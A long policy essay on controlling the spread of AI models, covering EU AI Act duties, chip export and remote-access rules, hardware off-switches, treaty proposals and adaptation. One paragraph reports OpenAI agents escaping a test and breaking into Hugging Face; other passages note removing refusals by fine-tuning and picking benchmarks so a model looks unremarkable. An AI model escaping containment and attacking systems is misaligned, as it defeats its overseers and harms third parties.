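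### Three cases

**A foreign company sells access.** Suppose an American developer keeps a very capable model on its own servers and sells access to a French company, which builds a tool for marking exams. The developer has placed the model on the Union market, so it owes all the model duties, including those for systemic risk, and needs a representative. The French company, as provider of the marking tool, will owe the stricter duties for high-risk systems once they take effect, since many educational systems count as high-risk. If the Commission asks the developer to withdraw the model, it can close European accounts the same day. The Act works best in this case because the developer owes the model duties, controls the only copy, and has European revenue to lose.

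An American developer may also supply its model to a company in Singapore, which builds a tool with it and sells the tool in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, the developer generally still counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company in Singapore becomes the provider and must produce documentation for a model it didn't train.

Under the EU AI Act, a foreign developer with no European office, customers or revenue can place a model on the market just by publishing weights that Europeans can download. The Act's definition, quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, requires a supply "in the course of commercial activity", whether paid or free. A company that gives away weights to attract business would probably meet this requirement, but a hobbyist might not.

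The developer's duties then depend on the licence and the model. If the model poses no systemic risk and the licence is genuinely open-source, the developer needs only the copyright policy and the public summary of training content, and doesn't need a representative. The reasoning is that publication already provides much of the information the other duties would require. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the architecture and instructions for use along with the weights. Hacker and colleagues warn in the third part of their series that several models commonly called open-source, including some from Mistral and Meta, may not qualify. Mistral Large 4's licence looks hard to reconcile with these conditions because it restricts selling the model as a service.

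A model with systemic risk loses the exemptions, even if it is fully open-source. Its developer has the same obligations as the American company in the first case, including appointing a representative. If the developer ignores them, the Commission can fine it but may have nothing in the Union to collect from. Even a cooperative developer could only take down its own download page, and copies held by others would remain.

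A Dutch company downloads the published model, trains it further on school essays and sells its own marking tool. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. Even then, it has to document only its own changes.

That is a very high bar. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. If the company trained a model with 52 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens, it would use

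6 × 52 billion × 100 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 100,000 times more. The threshold measures how much computation is used to change a model, not how the change affects its behavior, so a company could train away the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks and still be far below it.

The Dutch company has to meet the Act's requirements for its tool, but it doesn't have to assess the underlying model for systemic risk. Only the foreign developer owes that assessment, and it is outside the Union's reach. If the Dutch company had given the tool away under an open-source licence, it would be exempt from the requirements for the tool as well, unless the tool was high-risk, prohibited by the Act or subject to the Act's disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes.

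The duties can return to Europe in one case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the foreign developer has clearly excluded use in the Union, the guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product for the Union market as its provider. The Dutch company would then have to document a training process it never saw. This closes the gap formally, but it lets a developer avoid its duties by adding a sentence to the licence and leaves its European users with obligations they may be unable to meet.

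| Case | Foreign developer owes | European firm owes | What a withdrawal request could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells access | Basic duties, a representative, and the extra duties if the risk is systemic | Duties for the system it builds or uses | End of the service in the Union |
| Developer publishes weights, open-source, no systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary | Nothing until it builds or uses a system | Removal of the developer's download page |
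| Developer publishes weights, systemic risk | The same as a seller of such a model | Nothing until it builds or uses a system | The same, if the developer cooperates |
| European firm modifies published weights | As in the two rows above | Duties for its system; model duties only above the one-third limit | End of the firm's own product, if the firm counts as a model provider |

### Ways round the Act

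Other gaps take some ingenuity to exploit. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways a company could comply with the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. They sorted these into three groups: staying outside the Act's scope, fitting into an exemption, and getting placed in a more lightly regulated category. Their findings are about what the text seems to permit. They had little evidence of companies doing these things, and no court had yet interpreted the Act.

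Several of the gaps involve borders. A company could run its AI abroad and have staff there read the results before making a decision that affects Europeans. It could then argue that only a human decision, and no AI output, had entered the Union. It could also use ordinary software instead of staff, for example to merge several AI-generated labels for a video into one and send only that to Europe. The argument may well fail, because Bartylla's example of the foreign headquarters assessing job applicants is very similar, and on his reading EU law would often cover that case.

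Yew and colleagues also suggest that companies may move servers or training abroad. Moving servers seems less effective, because a deployer located in the Union is covered wherever its machines are. They report that a court refused to dismiss a case against Google under an Illinois privacy law, even though Google argued that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. Moving training may achieve more. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training elsewhere.

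A third possibility is for a developer to distil a large model into a smaller one whose training stays below 10²⁵ operations. The smaller model may keep much of the ability without being presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can still designate the model individually, but it first has to notice how capable the model is, and the developer can choose benchmarks that make it look unremarkable.

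Yew and colleagues recommend clearer drafting, which would deal with some of these problems. It would not help with the published weights in the second and third cases, because the text already places the duties on someone the EU may be unable to reach.

### One product for the world, or several

Supporters of market regulation hope it will also influence products sold outside their own market. A company may follow a large market's strict rules everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two, which is often called the Brussels effect. The company could instead make a separate version for the strict market or not sell there.

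Some of the Act's duties do encourage developers to offer the same model everywhere. A developer can't easily respect European copyright claims in one copy and ignore them in another without paying for a second training run. A safety test of the weights is equally informative in other countries, and a summary of the training content is public everywhere once the developer publishes it. Security against theft is also worth little unless it covers every copy.

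Rules about how people use a model are easier to confine to one region. A developer can block a feature, add a filter or delay a launch only for European customers. Mistral's choice of European or American servers shows that dividing a service by region is practical, though Anthropic found in June 2026 that dividing one by nationality is harder.

The cost of compliance probably matters less than the delay. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI product into compliance, which is very little for a large developer. Suppose a company sells €1 billion a year worldwide, including €100 million in Europe, and European requirements would delay a launch by three months. Delaying the launch everywhere would put €250 million of sales at risk, while delaying it only in Europe would put €25 million at risk. The company would launch elsewhere first, and developers have withheld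 some products from Europe.

The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice and are carrying it out. This suggests that the market is valuable enough to make foreign companies cooperate, though the claim comes from the regulator and doesn't show that the companies behave the same way elsewhere. Most likely, documentation, testing and security will spread with the model, while restrictions on access stay local. A small country acting alone can expect less cooperation, because its market is easier to leave.

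Avoiding the European market keeps a carmaker's cars out of Europe, but it may not keep out an AI model whose weights are published everywhere else. Even if the developer forbids Europeans to use the weights, they can still download a copy from someone who ignores the ban.

### Reaching the developer through others

Supporters reply that a foreign developer, or someone running its model, usually relies on other companies. These may include a bank to receive payments, an app store to reach phones, a cloud host to run the model and business customers to buy it. Many of these companies have offices in the regulating country and a great deal to lose there.

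Business customers may be the most willing to regulate developers. Hacker and colleagues argue that these customers have an interest in doing so because they want properly tested products and someone to share liability when things go wrong. A hospital doesn't need a court order to refuse to buy from a supplier that won't provide documentation.

Wang and colleagues argue more generally for looking beyond the developer. A general-purpose model has so many uses that rules aimed at the model tend to be broad but shallow, based on measures such as compute that are poor indicators of any particular harm. They would start from the harmful use and regulate the whole "risk chain" that leads to it. For example, a bank's check on money transfers works equally well against fraud whether the criminal used an American model, a Chinese one or none.

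The AI Act makes only limited use of intermediaries. It places duties on importers and distributors, and an app store that offers an AI product might count as a distributor. But Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, so a website where people download bare weights is neither an importer nor a distributor. The Act also leaves unchanged the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries, which generally protect a host that doesn't know it is storing something illegal. To regulate AI more fully through banks and cloud hosts, the EU would have to rely on other laws or pass new ones.

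Each of these intermediaries also has limited power over how models are used. Banks can cut off a paid service but have no payment to stop when a developer gives its weights away. A cloud host can shut down a rented server if someone tells it what is running there. A criminal group that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines needs no app store and has no customers who care about documentation. But it still needs the machines, which for a model the size of Mistral Large 4 are expensive and come from very few suppliers.

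## The case for controlling the chips, by national rule and by treaty

Supporters of chip controls focus on hardware because they accept that no government can confine a file. A large model cannot run without suitable chips, which are expensive physical objects from a very short supply chain. Even a criminal group with a free copy of a model still has to find the chips to run it. Whoever controls the chips can therefore limit what a copy does, whether its developer published it, a thief stole it or an AI agent made it.

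Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would let model weights circulate and put the safeguards in the hardware. He compares two older technologies. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Controls on physical equipment have worked better, since officials can trace it. Model weights, he writes, "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, does not want fewer open-weight models. Most countries can't train a large model of their own, so published weights are one of the few ways for them to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

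The hardware is concentrated. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, the data centres offered GPUs, the chips that most large models run on. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Nvidia designs most of the chips used at the frontier, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Sastry and colleagues, whom Gomes also cites, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can find a large data centre and count its chips, and a government can block a customer from getting more.

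The case for controlling chips is strongest for training, which takes thousands of them. Mistral Large 4 runs on eight, so a control that would stop someone from training such a model may be far too coarse to stop them from running a copy.

Some of the controls that supporters have in mind are already law, while others exist only on paper.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences to export chips | In force in the United States, with stricter bills before Congress |
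| Verification of where chips are | Nvidia is requiring it of some customers abroad; the Chip Security Act is before Congress |
| Checks on who rents chips abroad | In force since 19 November for large customers from 22 countries |
| Limits that a host enforces at inference | Commercial tools in use; the main compute thresholds cover only training |
| Limits built into the chip | Prototypes and proposals |
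| International inspection, or a shared off-switch | Proposals |

### Licences to export chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but how strictly depends on politics. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent anyone on a US restricted list from using the chips remotely.

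The policy made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 chip. President Trump said that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Members of both parties objected. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require a licence to export chips above a set level of power, ban sales of chips above a higher level to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill.

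Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar for at least 18 months sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. None was law yet, and the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed from the defence act.

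Export licensing sorts buyers by country. A company in an approved country can run any model on licensed chips, including a modified one that nobody has tested. Export licences can therefore help slow a rival state, but they do much less to prevent someone in a friendly country from running a dangerous copy.

### Where a chip is

A licence covers the journey the exporter declares. To check whether the chips reached their declared destination and stayed there, a government can send inspectors or use location verification, in which the chips report their own location.

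The most robust method relies on the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to cover the distance twice. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds,

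distance ≤ 300 km/ms × 8 ms ÷ 2 = 1,200 km.

Mainland China is farther from Singapore than that, so the chip cannot be there. The chip is probably less than 800 kilometres from Singapore, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler could make it seem nearer only by extracting its key and putting the key in another machine close to the server. The method therefore depends on how well the key is protected. It also can't show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. If a chip doesn't respond at all, it may have been smuggled, unplugged or put on a network with no outside connection, and someone has to go and look to find out which.

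The chip industry long doubted that any of this was practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland says the software can track processors for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking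 is infeasible for customers who cooperate, but it does not settle whether the software would work against an owner determined to deceive it.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its reputation suggests. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a press release from a House committee on China, says the act mandates location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March does not force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules. The bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) supports this reading. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion and gives "periodic on-site audits" as one example. Commerce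 would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose it.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly points out that if the audits are periodic rather than unannounced, an operator can move the chips before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by making some visits at short notice.

### Who is using it

A customer who is not allowed to buy a chip can still use it remotely, even if the chip stays where its licence says. After Washington tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that were barred from buying the chips could apparently rent time on them there, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

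In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the rule by spreading its work over several sites.

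Much of the checking falls on companies that never deal with the end customer. A chip supplier has to ask what checks the foreign data centre makes on its own customers, including who owns them, and keep records of the answers. The supplier must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so ignoring the signs doesn't protect a supplier. The rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so such a company can't avoid it by using an intermediary.

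The rule applies to chips already installed. Operators that were serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until about mid-February 2027. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and files monthly reports. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exception for systems that recommend products or content to shoppers and readers, though companies must report when they use the exception. BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about that claim.

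For the problem of copied models, the threshold is very high:

750 chips ÷ 8 chips per server ≈ 93 servers.

Under this rule, a Chinese company could rent more than 90 servers without a licence, each running its own copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4. That threshold is reasonable if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad. Tracking every working copy of a dangerous model would require checking customers who rent even a single server, which would involve vastly more customers and intrude much more on ordinary business.

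### What a host or a chip will refuse to run

Besides identifying its customers, a cloud provider could record which models they run, look for signs of misuse and refuse certain jobs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues list enforcement as one of the three things that control over compute makes possible. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such mechanisms that apply at inference by how ready each was and which adversaries it could withstand. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. A provider's external controls can at least keep working after further training removes a model's own safeguards.

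"Ready" here means that the technology is in commercial use, even if a regulator couldn't yet rely on it. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, gave the same rating to five and differed by one step on the other two.

Ansari also argues that controls at inference may matter more in future. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or attempts a task many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might then need only 10²⁴, with extra computation at inference making up the difference. This strengthens the case for chip controls, because a thief with one server would get less out of the same weights than a company with a thousand.

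A host can enforce limits only on its own machines, so limits on people who own their chips would have to be built into the chips. Gomes describes FlexHEG, a proposal to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could, for example, certify that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. They would also check in regularly with a licensing authority and lose some of their capabilities if they failed to. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, in a fixed number of instances, which would make an unauthorised copy useless on any chip that followed the rules.

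That last rule would do most to restore the control that copying takes away, but it is also the furthest from working. Gomes cites Keyfort, a system that moves a protected program between machines without letting anyone clone it, as partial evidence that the rule is possible. Keyfort's published timings are for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, and Mistral Large 4's weights are more than 60 million times larger. Most protected environments of this kind also run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, which were about 12 times as fast on average in tests with DeepSeek models. Gomes acknowledges that securing the GPU as well is an unsolved problem for large models.

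### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Court cases show that people evade the existing controls on a commercial scale. According to the US Justice Department, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, hiding their destination with false shipping papers. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on fewer chips, though they were newer and faster. The smuggled chips would fill more than 600 servers, each able to run Large 4.

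In November 2025, prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable reports that in March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to send billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro was indicted that month, and ZDNet Korea says the case prompted the committee's vote on the Chip Security Act. According to the office of Senator Mike Rounds, reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, sponsored by Rounds, to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. These figures cover only detected smuggling, so the total must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

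Companies can sometimes get around chip controls without smuggling. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model and take the result home. No chip crossed a border illegally, and location verification would have shown every chip where it was supposed to be, because only a file went back to China.

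The November rule would probably catch the same arrangement today. If the servers held eight chips each, the company was renting about 2,400, more than three times the threshold. But the data centre would have to know that its customer was Chinese and be willing to say so. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help reveal undeclared chips but not who was renting them.

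People draw opposite lessons from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American ones in January 2025. Gomes takes it as evidence that export controls can't prevent capable models from emerging. The House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, and argues for stricter enforcement. Both may be right, because export controls can let some chips through and still make buyers pay more, wait longer and work with fewer chips. The controls are therefore of some use against a company that needs thousands of chips for training, but of much less use against someone who needs eight.

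### Why holders of this view want a treaty

American rules can't reach a Chinese company that trains on Chinese chips, and they give China a strong reason to make more of its own. A single third country with a few thousand suitable chips and no interest in the rules could also host any model that other governments had banned, and customers anywhere could use it over the internet. In its November rule, the United States threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. But the threat works only on countries that need American trade, and supporters of a treaty would rather have the host's consent.

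The most far-reaching proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher, separates the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. States would locate the chips, monitor their use and be able to shut them down. The "Halt" is an agreement to use that capacity to stop frontier development until it can continue safely. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore build the Off Switch together and argue about the Halt later.

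MIRI followed this with a draft treaty in November 2025. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. This is far stricter than the American threshold of about 750 H100s, but it would still exempt a single eight-chip server. MIRI's priority is to prevent new and more dangerous models, so the exemption matters less to its plan than it would to someone worried about copies of existing models.

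*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a approach called compute security that needs less trust between great powers. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like the material for nuclear weapons. Officials would track where each chip was, license its sale and resale, and inspect it in person. Firmware, the software built into the chip, could disable it if it left its approved location or if someone tampered with it. The main aim is to keep the chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Washington and Beijing share this interest even while they compete, so each could adopt the measures for its own reasons.

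Gomes goes further and proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Chips would automatically report to the new body how much compute each training run used and whether the developer had completed safety tests. Unexplained patterns of use, missing reports or credible accusations would trigger closer inspection. A state that persistently broke the rules could lose its certification and eventually its supply of chips. Like the nuclear agency, the body would have to rely on member states to impose that last penalty.

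Some parts of chip policy need a treaty more than others. Dennis and colleagues compared nine policy areas in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024) and found strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips. Customers can move from a strict cloud provider to a lax one in another country within a day, so national rules for providers are easy to evade unless countries coordinate them. The supply of chips depends on a few countries that can already restrict it among themselves, and a wider agreement would have to satisfy both the selling countries and the states they refuse to supply. On this evidence, a common standard for customer checks would be a better first aim than a worldwide scheme for allocating chips.

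### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A treaty on compute would need at least the United States and China, which together have most of the chips. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to an official dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After a second summit, in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange likely in November. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* adds that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", so he did not enter the talks seeking restrictions.

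Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned relevant possible topics, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. China said it was ready to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

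The results so far are modest. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Public reports do not make clear whether the formal round of talks promised for November took place. Two days before the summit, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The announcements contain no limit on compute and no inspection of chips.

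The two sides moved further apart on chips themselves. BIS released the remote-access rule three days before the summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained after the meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere. Doing so may well help them agree on incident reports, but it takes the one issue that a treaty on compute would have to settle off the agenda.

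The national rules conflict with the treaty. The rules treat China as an adversary that must be denied American chips, while the treaty depends on China letting inspectors see its own. Supporters can reply that export controls give Washington something to trade, and that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each was trying to get ahead. But China would have to believe that the United States would ease its restrictions in return, and the bills before Congress suggest it would not.

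### Whose hand is on the switch

Many governments would object to running their hospitals and ministries on chips that a foreign power could turn off. Heim, whom Gomes cites, observes that a remote off-switch could deter even America's allies from using such chips. They might turn to Chinese suppliers instead, and then the scheme would cover fewer chips and Washington would have less influence. Gomes would divide the authority, so that a chip would obey a shutdown order only if several parties had signed it with their own cryptographic keys, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Regional bodies such as the African Union could verify compliance in their own areas.

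Shared keys answer the objection about sovereignty but make a shutdown slower, and a slow off-switch is of little use to governments that want one for emergencies. If Washington and Beijing must both sign, each has a veto, and they would have to agree in advance which emergencies justify a shutdown. If a majority is enough, other countries could switch off a country's data centres against its will. The same choice arises in MIRI's proposal.

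A related worry is concentration of power, which would remain even if all the chips stayed in one country. Vipra, another of Gomes's sources, argues that a government able to monitor and stop computing could use that power against lawful activity it disliked, or to favour certain companies. Recent American policy gives this some support. In August 2025 the government allowed certain chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and by January 2026 it wanted 25% on the H200, though neither payment made anyone safer. Gomes proposes public logs of every enforcement action, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and a formal role for civil society groups. These measures would make abuse easier to see, but they would be less help against a government that could already monitor and stop computing and had decided to ignore them.

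Even if every new chip carried the controls, existing chips would keep working for years without them. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out ozone-depleting chemicals and tolerated a long transition. He also answers the objection that military and other isolated systems can't report over the internet. Their chips could carry offline licences that expire unless someone renews them in person.

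The comparison with the ozone layer holds for models that will need chips nobody has made yet, but it is weaker for models already in circulation. The chips that run those models are already in use, and compressed versions need fewer of them each year. Controls on new hardware could limit who trains the next generation of models and how many copies anyone can run at once, but they would do little about a group that already has a copy of a model and a server to run it.

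## The case for accepting that models spread

People who hold the fourth view argue that capable models will reach every country regardless of what governments do, so policy should punish harmful uses and strengthen potential targets. For example, a hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer from intruders, whether or not they use AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the view its best-known form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model usually can't recognise misuse because it lacks the context. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. He might ask a model to summarise their public profiles and then write each of them a persuasive email. Marketers make similar requests every day, so a model that refused the criminal would have to refuse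 them too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the emails no matter who or what wrote them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes a more moderate position. It proposes keeping some controls on models but adding "adaptation", which means reducing the harm an AI capability does at a given level of spread. The paper compares this combination to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

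### Three claims that can come apart

Supporters tend to conflate three claims: that nobody can prevent models from spreading, that the spread is good, and that defences can keep up with it. Any of these could be true without the others.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can keep watch on the most advanced models of the time, since these stay few and expensive. But keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it gets harder every year, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium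 needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes the political drawbacks of trying to keep an ability scarce. A government would have to restrict published weights, then access through APIs, and eventually what researchers may share. These arguments support the claim that a permanent ban would fail, but they don't rule out a delay. Toner favours short delays, while Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread by a few months at most.

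The benefits of letting models spread are easiest to see in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, the website where Mistral and others publish weights. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), investigators at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. No foreign government can switch off such a copy the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5. Outside researchers can also examine published weights. Competition between models improves security as well, because when thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all.

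These would be benefits even if governments could stop models from spreading, but they don't cancel the harms. People have used open-weight models to make sexual images of children and of adults who didn't consent.

Kapoor and Narayanan use history to argue that defences can keep up. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But they admit that the first internet worms gave attackers the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The precedent suggests that defenders eventually catch up, but that attackers do a good deal of damage before then.

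### How an adaptation buffer works

Toner's proposal is to make use of the time before a dangerous ability becomes common, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It works as follows:

1. A developer trains a model with a new dangerous ability and keeps the weights private. Tests show what the model can do, sometimes before it is finished.
2. Governments and companies now know what criminals will probably be able to do later, so they can start to prepare.
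3. Defenders repair weaknesses, often with the help of the new model itself.
4. Someone publishes a comparable model, or training one becomes cheap. The ability is now widely available, and the buffer is over.

The plan succeeds if step 3 takes less time than the buffer lasts. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or by delaying the release of models that have them. Toner values the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a while, and to that extent she agrees with people who want to guard the weights.

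Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by the stage at which they interrupt an attack. Some make the attempt harder, some make it less likely to succeed, and some limit the damage afterwards. The table uses these categories to sort measures suggested by Bernardi and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan.

| Aim | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Make the attempt harder | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers across borders | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials |
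| Make it less likely to succeed | Finding and repairing flaws, sharing information about attacks | Disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Limit the damage | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Factories that can quickly scale up vaccines and treatments |

Toner says that she is an expert in neither field and offers her lists only as a sketch.

### When repairs take longer than the interval

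Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

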